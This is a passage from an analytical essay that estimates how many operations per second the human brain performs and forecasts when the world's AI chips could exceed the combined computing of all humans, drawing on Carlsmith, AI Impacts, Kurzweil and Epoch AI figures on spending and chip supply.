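Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and got lower figures. The first used Deep Speech 2, a Baidu program that could transcribe speech about as accurately as people. It needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler judged that this task occupies at least a thousandth of the brain, which makes the whole brain equivalent to at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Another comparison used Google's translation system, which needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation takes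 1% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to about 10^13 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts quotes Drexler as concluding that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". That figure leaves room for his comparisons to be wrong by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

They could be wrong by that much. If transcribing speech takes only a millionth of the brain, the first comparison gives 10^15 instead of 10^12. A person who writes down a sentence normally also understands it, and can notice that it is a joke or remember it a week later. Deep Speech 2 did not have to do any of that, so it may have done the work of a much smaller part of the brain than Drexler assumed.

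Comparisons with machines can also mislead if they use tasks that brains do badly. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of neural activity, but a chip does it in one operation. An estimate based on mental arithmetic would therefore put the brain's computing capacity far too low. Recognising objects is a fairer test, because animals that failed to spot food or predators were less likely to survive.

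### The least energy a computation can use

Energy provides an upper limit instead of an estimate. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always costs some energy. Before the erasure a memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 whatever was there before, so the number of states the memory could be in has halved. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of the memory and its surroundings to shrink. The surroundings have to make up for the loss, and they do so by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

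energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain is at about 310 kelvins (37 °C) and runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

- Least energy per erased bit = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10^−21 joules.
- Most erasures per second = 20 / (3.0 × 10^−21) = 7 × 10^21.

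The 20 watts used here is at the high end of published figures for the brain's power, which start at about 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of that power goes to upkeep instead of signalling. If the brain uses 10 watts and 40% goes to upkeep, the limit falls to 2 × 10^21 erasures per second. That makes little difference when the other estimates vary by factors of thousands.

### From erased bits to operations

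The limit applies to erasures, and converting it into FLOP/s takes an assumption about how many bits each operation erases:

| Assumption | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Each operation erases one bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Each 8-bit operation takes in two numbers, puts out one, and so erases 8 bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| Each 8-bit multiplication erases 512 bits, as in an efficient digital circuit | 10^19 |

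The last two rows describe an ideal computer that does ordinary arithmetic on the brain's power supply, and the brain might not work that way. An operation erases nothing if its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. Adding 3 and 5 to get 8 loses information, because 8 could also be 2 plus 6. A machine that keeps the 3 along with the 8 can recover the 5. In principle a computer can do any calculation in this reversible way using only modestly more time and memory, so the number of erasures does not strictly limit how much useful computation it can do.

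Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a bridge. Suppose each brick in a new bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, we can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks would do the same job.

An upper limit on the FLOP/s needed depends on assuming that the smallest useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to replace such a step. Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, expected both assumptions to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception mostly consists of throwing information away. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye from a rock flying towards someone's head, but the brain needs them only to decide whether to duck left or right. However,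 Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought it possible that some processes in the brain are nearly reversible and contribute to its computing.

The brain's actual energy use is more convincing evidence than the theoretical minimum. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT to pass on roughly one bit. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, releases about 25 kT when it breaks down, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. If so, the brain can do at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

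Carlsmith notes that this argument no longer depends on Landauer's principle. If the brain's parts use far more energy than the minimum, the minimum does not limit them. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching a person's performance takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that even 10^20 is more than enough.

The most detailed emulations would need 10^25 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the highest limit in the table. The two figures are compatible because most of the emulations' arithmetic would simulate chemistry that a computer may not need to simulate to match a person's performance.

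### Counting messages between neurons

The Graph 500 benchmark measures a computer's speed on problems limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic. The computer stores a huge random network of points joined by links called edges. It starts at one point, visits all its neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on until it has found every point it can reach. Its score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of edges it follows divided by the time taken.

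AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats the brain as a network of this kind. Neurons are the points, synapses are the links, and a spike that reaches a synapse counts as following one link:

TEPS = 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14

In November 2014 the fastest machine on this test, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside the brain's range. AI Impacts chose this measure partly because spikes are much easier to count than operations. It also suspects that communication limits what the brain can do, since the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to communicate internally.

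The comparison treats a spike and a followed link as equally informative, and leaves out all communication within a neuron. It also compares rather different networks, since each point in the benchmark has about 32 links and a neuron has several thousand.

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts averaged the ratio between them across eight supercomputers and got about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 1.1 × 10^16 and 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts published a slightly lower range, 9 × 10^15 to 3.37 × 10^17 FLOP/s, because it divided by the median ratio of 1.9 billion instead of the average.

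The first half of this estimate repeats the synapse calculation, since both multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate, so the two estimates are not independent. The conversion then counts each spike as about 590 operations, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 590 comes from supercomputers and reflects how engineers of the time divided their budgets between processors and connections, a balance that changes from one generation of machines to the next. If they had bought more processors and kept the same connections, the brain estimate would have been higher. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline*, which uses the converted figures, warns that their range does not show how reliable the method is.

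Christiano suggested comparing bytes per second instead. By his rough estimate, neurons send about 10^11 bytes per second to other neurons nearby and 10^9 across longer distances. NVIDIA's V100 moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. If the chip communicates better than the brain, perhaps it also computes at least as well, which would put the brain at or below the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s.

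But comparing memory gives the opposite result. Storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses at one byte each would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The answer depends on which feature of the chip one compares. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and gives them little weight.

### A weighed judgement and a median

Carlsmith considered all of these methods in judging that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. He relied mainly on the count of signals at synapses and used the vision networks and the energy limit as checks.

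These probabilities express Carlsmith's own confidence. He trained in philosophy, and he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The experts he interviewed were not a representative sample, and he suspects that his way of finding them favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a much wider range, from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18, a thousand times Carlsmith's figure. But AI Impacts was summarising published estimates and did not try to work out which were right. On another page it lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 and remarks that some do not look credible.

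A median counts every published estimate equally, even when the estimates answer different questions. The median of Moravec's 10^14, Carlsmith's 10^15 and the three main emulation levels of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 is 10^18. Leaving out the two most detailed emulations lowers it to 10^15, without any new evidence about the brain. Authors also borrow one another's synapse counts and firing rates, so ten similar figures may amount to only two or three independent ones. Someone who weighs the estimates by judgement can allow for all this, but the result depends on how good that judgement is.

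For matching what people can do, Carlsmith's figure is therefore the better central estimate. The median is more useful as a high one, partly because it happens to equal Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for an emulation that tracks spikes and synapses. Together with the bottom of Carlsmith's range, this gives three brain estimates for working out the crossing date:

| Brain estimate | Operations per second | What supports it | H100s needed for one brain, at peak 8-bit speed |
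|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^13 | One operation per spike, at the lowest synapse count and firing rate; Drexler's translation comparison | 1/200 |
| Middle | 10^15 | Carlsmith's overall judgement | 1/2 |
| High | 10^18 | AI Impacts' median; the simplest of the three emulation levels | 500 |

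## When would hardware pass the human total if it grew tenfold every five years?

If the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows tenfold every five years from its December 2026 level, it will match the human total in about 2036, assuming the middle estimate that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match one brain. With the low estimate of 10^13, it has already matched the total, and with the high estimate of 10^18, it will do so in about 2051. Capacity has recently grown faster, at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would match the human total in 2031 with the middle estimate and 2039 with the high estimate.

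### The human total

United Nations projections put the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. Multiplying 8.3 billion by each of the three brain estimates gives:

| Brain estimate | Human total, operations per second | H100e needed | AI chips sold by December 2026, as a share of the total |
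|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 42 million | just over 100% |
| Middle, 10^15 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 billion | 1.1% |
| High, 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 4.2 trillion | 0.001% |

Population barely affects the crossing date. Choosing one of the two population figures over the other changes it by about ten days. StatisticsTimes expects more than 9 billion people by 2037, which would delay the crossing by about two months. Even the peak of 10.6 billion that the Census Bureau projects for 2092 would delay it by only half a year. If hardware grew faster than tenfold every five years, these differences would be smaller.

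With the low estimate, the AI chips sold to date passed the human total in the autumn of 2026. The chips actually running come to 29 to 36 million H100e, still short of the 42 million needed. Counting phones, PCs and other machines as well would put the crossing at about 2025. These results should carry little weight, because the brain estimate is far too rough to date the crossing to a particular year.

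### Where the five-year rule comes from

The tenfold-in-five-years rule comes partly from the 58% annual growth that Hilbert and López measured in the capacity of general-purpose computers between 1986 and 2007. The rule also matches a much longer record of how much computing a dollar buys. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several measurements of this. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that computing per dollar had grown 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold in a little over five years. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber later extended a similar series to 2014 and got almost the same rate. Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, found that tenfold growth took 5.6 years for instructions per dollar but 7.7 years for floating-point operations per dollar.

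Some of these studies share data, so they are not fully independent. Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, and much of the data in the series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended also came from Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection of processor prices, so their figure of 5.6 years is the more useful confirmation.

Growth was also uneven. Nordhaus found that computing per dollar grew less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then about 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote, which is tenfold in about four years. Over roughly the same period, general-purpose capacity took five years to grow tenfold, so the two five-year figures match partly because they cover different stretches of time.

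Prices then fell more slowly. Using data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts found that the cheapest 32-bit computing was falling in price at a rate that would make it ten times cheaper in 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI found a milder slowdown in its own data on GPUs, with a tenfold improvement taking 7.6 years for 16-bit operations per dollar and 9.8 years for the top GPUs. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the University of Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton also allowed for new types of chip and for cloud computing. They concluded that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

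AI chips have brought the rate back close to the old rule. Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on them grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, or tenfold in 5.8 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or tenfold in 7.5 to 4.5 years, which includes the rule's 58% a year. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits they use, so switching to numbers with fewer bits does not count as progress. But three years is a short period, and most of the gain came when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Before mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year.

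The rule is therefore a reasonable summary of the long run, though it has failed for a decade at a time. It would describe total capacity only if spending on hardware stayed fairly steady, because capacity grows faster than computing per dollar when spending rises quickly.

### From a capacity to a date

Let C be the capacity now and H the human total. After t years of tenfold growth every five years, capacity is C × 10^(t/5). Setting this equal to H and taking logarithms gives the wait:

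t = 5 × log10(H / C)

The logarithm, log10, is the number of powers of ten between the two figures. For the AI chips of December 2026 and the middle brain estimate, H / C is 8.3 × 10^24 divided by 9.0 × 10^22, or 92. The logarithm of 92 is 1.96. At five years per power of ten, the chips would pass the human total after 9.8 years, in the autumn of 2036.

The next table repeats this calculation for eight starting points. It takes the 2007 figures as describing the middle of that year.

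| Starting point | Operations or instructions per second | Low estimate, 10^13 | Middle estimate, 10^15 | High estimate, 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2028 | 2038 | 2053 |
| All computers counted, 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 2020 | 2030 | 2045 |
| All hardware, end of 2015, lower figure | 2 × 10^20 | 2029 | 2039 | 2054 |
| All hardware, end of 2015, upper figure | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2024 | 2034 | 2049 |
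| GPUs and TPUs, early 2023 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 2029 | 2039 | 2054 |
| AI chips, mid-2026 | 6.2 × 10^22 | 2027 | 2037 | 2052 |
| AI chips, December 2026 | 9.0 × 10^22 | already passed | 2036 | 2051 |
| AI chips and all other machines, December 2026 | 1.4 × 10^23 | already passed | 2035 | 2050 |

Each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by five years, so the low and high estimates give dates 25 years apart for every starting point. The starting point matters less, since with the middle estimate all eight give dates between 2030 and 2039, even though their capacities range from 6.4 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^23.

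Some of the dates have already turned out to be wrong. At tenfold growth every five years, the world's machines would have passed the low human total in 2020 if we start from all the computers counted in 2007, and in 2024 if we start from the upper figure for 2015. At the end of 2024, AI chips could perform 1.3 × 10^22 operations per second and other machines probably no more than 5 × 10^22, which together are less than the low human total of 8.3 × 10^22.

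The date also moves whenever real growth differs from the rule. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth for the latest year, which equals 2.1 years of growth under the rule. Repeating the calculation after such a year gives a date about one year earlier. This is why the calculation gives early 2037 when it starts from the AI chips of mid-2026, and late 2036 when it starts from those of December.

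### Why 2007 and 2026 give nearly the same date

With the middle brain estimate, starting from the general-purpose computers of 2007 gives a crossing in early 2038, and starting from the AI chips of mid-2026 gives one in early 2037. The closeness of these dates might suggest that the world's computing capacity grew tenfold every five years over those 19 years. At that rate, the 2007 figure of 6.4 × 10^18 would have grown to 4 × 10^22 by mid-2026, and the AI chips had 6.2 × 10^22.

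The agreement is mostly luck, because the two figures count different machines in different units. Two choices make growth between them look much faster than it was:

- The 2007 figure leaves out graphics chips, signal processors and microcontrollers. Including them makes the starting capacity 30 times larger and brings the date forward from 2038 to 2030.
- The 2026 figure counts 8-bit operations. An H100 is 30 times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what the older series measured. Counting the AI chips that way pushes their date back from 2037 to 2044.

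With both changes, the dates are 14 years apart. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because converting graphics-chip speeds into instructions may have inflated the larger 2007 total. If that total was inflated tenfold, the date based on it would be 2035 instead of 2030.

Growth did not follow the rule in the years in between either. It appears to have been well below 58% a year for much of the time before 2023, and for AI chips it has been far above 58% since then. The slow and fast periods happened to average out to near the rule when measured in these units.

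The 2026 starting points are still the best because they are recent, so any error in the growth rate has had less time to build up. Carlsmith also judged that 8-bit numbers are probably precise enough for the signals at a synapse, so the chip figures and his brain estimate are at least in similar units. The 2007 starting point adds almost no evidence that hardware would pass the human total in 2036 or 2037.

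### If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and growth of the total stock should settle towards the same rate. Capacity then multiplies by ten in 2.5 years instead of five, so the wait becomes:

t = 2.5 × log10(H / C)

| Starting point | Low estimate, 10^13 | Middle estimate, 10^15 | High estimate, 10^18 |
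|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | 2017 | 2022 | 2030 |
| All computers counted, 2007 | 2014 | 2019 | 2026 |
| All hardware, end of 2015, lower figure | 2022 | 2027 | 2035 |
| All hardware, end of 2015, upper figure | 2020 | 2025 | 2032 |
| GPUs and TPUs, early 2023 | 2026 | 2031 | 2039 |
| AI chips, mid-2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2039 |
| AI chips, December 2026 | already passed | 2031 | 2039 |

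The first four rows show how badly the recent growth rate fits earlier decades and should not be read as forecasts. If the capacity of all computers in 2007 had grown 2.5-fold every year, it would have passed the middle human total in 2019, but their real capacity that year was thousands of times smaller than the human total. The last row leaves out phones and PCs because their capacity is growing much more slowly. If it stayed at 5 × 10^22, it would make up less than 1% of the human total by 2031 anyway.

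With the faster growth, a factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by 2.5 years instead of five, so the low and high estimates are about 12.5 years apart instead of 25. The date therefore depends less on what neuroscientists eventually learn about synapses and more on whether the growth lasts. Switching between the two growth rates moves the date by about five years with the middle estimate and by twelve with the high estimate.

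Other adjustments to the December 2026 figure have smaller effects:

| Adjustment | Delay if capacity grows tenfold in five years | Delay at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the chips that are running | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Use 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| Assume chips achieve 40% of their peak | 2 years | 1 year |

All three adjustments together, with the longer delay for chips that are not yet running, cut the capacity to about an eighth. Under the middle estimate, hardware would then pass the human total in 2041 under the five-year rule and in 2034 at 2.5-fold growth. The adjustments move the date less than a tenfold change in the brain estimate would.

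To reach the middle human total in 2031, chip buyers would have to own 92 times as much AI computing as they did in December 2026. The formula assumes that they can pay for it and find the electricity. If hardware grew tenfold every five years, they would need the same amount of computing but would have five more years to build it.

### The world's computers in human minds

AI Impacts made a similar comparison for the end of 2015, but divided the world's computing capacity by the needs of a single brain. With its median brain estimate of 10^18, all the world's hardware could run 200 to 1,500 minds if it ran them as efficiently as brains do, adding at most about 0.00002% to the number of human minds. With the lowest brain estimate on its list, 3 × 10^13, and its highest hardware estimate, the result was about 50 million minds, or roughly 1% of the population.

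The same division gives much larger figures for December 2026. The world's machines could run about 140,000 minds if each mind needs 10^18 operations per second, or 4.7 billion if each needs 3 × 10^13. Some of the increase comes from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what AI Impacts priced in 2015, the world's machines can perform roughly 10^22 operations per second, enough for about 10,000 minds at the higher requirement or 330 million at the lower one.

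Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. That is about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, twice AI Impacts' highest estimate for all the world's hardware in 2015. It equals the computing capacity of about 3,000 human brains by AI Impacts' median estimate, or 3 million by Carlsmith's.

AI Impacts also charted how the number of minds might grow. Most of its projections assumed that hardware would grow 25% a year, the upper end of its estimate for 2007 to 2015. One used 86%, the earlier growth rate of application-specific chips. According to a summary on an online forum, the figures meant that computers would pass all humans sometime before the end of the 22nd century.

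That range is easy to reproduce. At 25% a year, capacity takes 10.3 years to multiply by ten, and at 86% it takes 3.7. With 8.3 billion people, AI Impacts' figures give:

| Brain estimate | Hardware at the end of 2015 | Growth a year | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 86% | 2024 |
| 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 25% | 2085 |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^20 | 25% | 2094 |
| 10^25 | 2 × 10^20 | 25% | 2166 |

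The earliest date has passed, and hardware has not overtaken the human total. That date assumed the world would have 2.5 × 10^23 operations per second by 2024, and it still has fewer. The latest date depends on slow growth and on a brain estimate of 10^25, which Sandberg and Bostrom calculated for an emulation that tracks the chemistry inside each part of a neuron. Starting from the AI chips of December 2026, even this brain estimate gives 2086 under the five-year rule and 2057 at 2.5-fold growth.

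Most of the 140 years between the first row and the last therefore come from the brain estimates, not from the hardware figures.

### Forecasts by Hilbert and Kelly

When the 2007 inventory came out, Martin Hilbert said in Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* that computers could match the nerve impulses of all human brains by the end of the century. He added that he did not mean such computers would be as intelligent as people.

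His own figures imply a much earlier date. Hilbert and López equate the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second of 2007 with the maximum number of nerve impulses in 64 people. That is 10^17 impulses per second for each brain, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range because it assumes maximum activity instead of the average. The total for 8.3 billion people is 8.3 × 10^26. The capacity of general-purpose computers would have to double 27 times from its 2007 level to reach that total, which would happen in about 2048 at Hilbert's doubling time of 18 months. "By the end of the century" may simply have been cautious wording.

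Technology writer Kevin Kelly treated the internet and everything connected to it as one machine. In *Dimensions of the One Machine*, a late-2000s post on The Technium, he estimated that this machine had about 1.7 × 10^17 transistors, compared with 10^11 neurons in a brain. He also counted 55 trillion links between web pages and compared them with the brain's synapses. He concluded that the machine was roughly equal to one human brain and expected it to pass 6 billion brains between 2020 and 2040.

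Starting at one brain in 2007, the machine would need 32.5 doublings to reach 6 billion. It would get there in 2040 if it doubled every year, and in 2020 if it doubled every five months. Kelly thought it could grow faster than its individual computers did, since their number and connections were growing too. But counts of transistors and web links don't measure operations per second. Going by the count of instructions in 2007, the world's computers already equaled 196,000 brains at 10^15 operations per second each, or 200 at 10^18. Kelly's range for the crossing includes the dates for the middle brain estimate, but it doesn't support them because his starting point was too far off.

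### Kurzweil's forecasts

The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known dates. In a 2002 talk, Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he estimated that all human brains together performed 10^26 calculations per second and that machines performed millions of times fewer. He expected machines to exceed the human total in the 2020s, at least in the amount of hardware.

His figure for the machines was about right. In the inventory of all computers, total capacity was 1.8 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2000 and was growing 95% a year, which gives roughly 7 × 10^18 for 2002. The figure of 10^26 is about 14 million times larger.

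Three years later he published the formulas behind his forecasts in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He made three main assumptions about what computers had to match and how fast they would improve:

- Simulating what every region of the brain does takes 10^16 calculations per second. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19, but he used the lower figure.
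- The human race amounts to 10 billion brains, and so to 10^26 calculations per second.
- Computing per dollar grows at a rate that itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. By his account, computing power doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005.

His argument for the last assumption starts from a feedback loop in which the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and better computers help people learn more. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added that the resources people put into computing also grow exponentially. With that addition, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by resources, so its percentage growth rate keeps rising.

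He fitted a curve of this kind to data from the 20th century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)

For 2023 the exponent is 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11, or 16.0, the same as in his estimate for one brain. Under the formula, $1,000 would therefore buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023. One cent would buy the same amount in 2037, and $1,000 would buy the whole human race's computing in 2049.

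Prices have fallen much more slowly than this. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by eight gives 1.75 × 10^11 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.75 × 10^14 for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 for the same date, over 600 times more. Gaming cards do a little better per dollar than the average AI chip. Three RTX 4060 cards cost about $900 in 2023 and performed up to 3.6 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, almost 30 times less than Kurzweil's estimate for one brain.

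If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year from the end of 2025, his milestones arrive much later:

| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | Date at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One brain, 10^16, for $1,000 | 2023 | 2036 |
| One brain, 10^16, for one cent | 2037 | 2065 |
| The human race, 10^26, for $1,000 | 2049 | 2094 |

The delay grows from 13 years to 45 because his curve keeps getting steeper. On that curve, computing per dollar grows 2.2-fold a year by 2026, compared with a measured 1.49-fold, and 2.8-fold a year by 2049. His brain estimate also makes the first milestone harder to reach. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in about 2030, and $1,000 already buys more than Moravec's estimate of 10^14.

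*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, supports Kurzweil's view. It extends his chart to 2023 and describes the trend since 1900 as having persisted "essentially unabated". That description fits the chart better than it fits his predicted dates. His curve rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a shortfall of one or two powers looks small on the chart, but it can delay the date when a given amount of computing costs $1,000 by more than ten years.

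His forecast for the whole world has held up somewhat better, because companies have been spending much more on chips. The combined computing capacity of AI chips in December 2026 would have to grow about 1,100-fold to reach his 10^26. It would reach that figure in 2034 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 2042 under the five-year rule. Reaching it before the end of the 2020s would take almost tenfold growth every year. With the middle brain estimate and 8.3 billion people, the required growth would still be about 4.4-fold a year, much faster than the total stock of AI chips has recently grown.

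## Can hardware keep growing faster than tenfold in five years?

The computing capacity of AI chips will probably keep growing faster than tenfold in five years until at least 2030, because that requires only modest increases in spending. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, or almost a hundredfold in five years, is much harder to sustain. By 2031 it would require about a tenth of the world's economic output and more electricity than the United States now generates. If growth slows in 2028 to tenfold every five years, AI chips would pass the middle estimate of the human total in 2034 instead of 2031.

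### Spending and computing per dollar

The computing power companies buy in a year equals the money they spend times the computing each dollar buys, so the two growth factors multiply. The four largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), raised their capital spending by 84%, from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote in May 2026 that hyperscaler spending was growing about 70% a year and that AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain in cost-effectiveness for 2023 to 2025 alone is 49%.

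| Growth in spending | Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in computing bought |
|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 30% a year | 2.2 times a year |
| 70% a year | 49% a year | 2.5 times a year |
| 84%, from 2024 to 2025 | 49% a year | 2.7 times |

The last two rows match the measured growth in chip sales, which was 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. The close match is partly coincidental, because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers. Figures in Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, imply that AI servers took 44% of the four companies' capital spending in 2024 and would take 57% in 2025. If that happened, chip purchases grew faster than total spending, and computing per dollar improved by less than 49%. The share can't pass 100%, so its rise can add to the growth in chip purchases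 for only a few years.

The 49% may not last either, because most of it came from the switch to Blackwell chips. If the rate fell back to the historical 30%, spending growth of 70% a year would raise sales 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold in 2.9 years.

Beating the five-year rule is far easier. Tenfold growth in five years requires growth of 58% a year. Better chips provide 30–49% a year, so spending has to grow by only 6–22% a year to make up the difference. Even at 22%, spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would reach $2.7 trillion in 2031.

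### Why spending can't keep growing 70% a year

Total capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, by You's estimate. That is almost 1% of gross world product, or 3% of US GDP. Five more years of growth at 70% a year would multiply this spending by 1.7^5, or about 14. If the world economy grew 5% a year in money terms, AI spending would then be about a tenth of gross world product.

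You's own argument starts with the leading laboratories. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold a year. A laboratory can outgrow the world for a while by taking over chips that other companies were using. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. With little left to take over, they can then grow only as fast as the industry builds. For them to keep quadrupling every year, the whole industry would have to more than double its annual spending each year, even after allowing for better chips. You thought this feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

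That condition could be met. If AI made the economy grow several times faster, $14 trillion a year might be an ordinary investment. But the faster growth would have to come before most of the spending, because investors need the income to pay for the next round of chips, and factories and power plants take years to build. Even at constant spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, so the prediction does not imply a sudden stop.

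Funding for this growth already shows signs of strain. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once that happens, further growth depends on savings, loans and outside investors. Investors have been willing so far. Broadcom said in September 2026 that it was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion went to a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

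Anthropic can offer lenders rapidly growing revenue, which rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI found that by the third quarter the company was spending almost $10 billion on computing every three months, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In a separate analysis in August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

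Forecasts of total investment imply slower growth. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centers by 2030, according to Quartz. Spending a constant $1 trillion a year from 2026 to 2030 would nearly reach that total. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2026 and grew 70% a year, the five-year total would be $19 trillion.

### Chips, packaging and memory

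An AI chip depends on three scarce products. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes them as follows:

- Advanced logic wafers are the silicon discs that carry the circuits doing the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them with its most advanced processes.
- Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory into one working unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the logic and feed it data quickly.

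Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, but packaging and HBM have almost no other buyers, so those supplies grow only as fast as manufacturers add production lines. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

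In April 2025, Dean estimated how fast these supplies could grow. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix, the leading memory maker, expected demand for HBM to grow at a similar rate. Dean thought both would beat their plans and double output each year, but he divided this growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The area of chips produced would then grow about 1.65-fold a year. He multiplied this by 1.35 for better chip designs to get his forecast that computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

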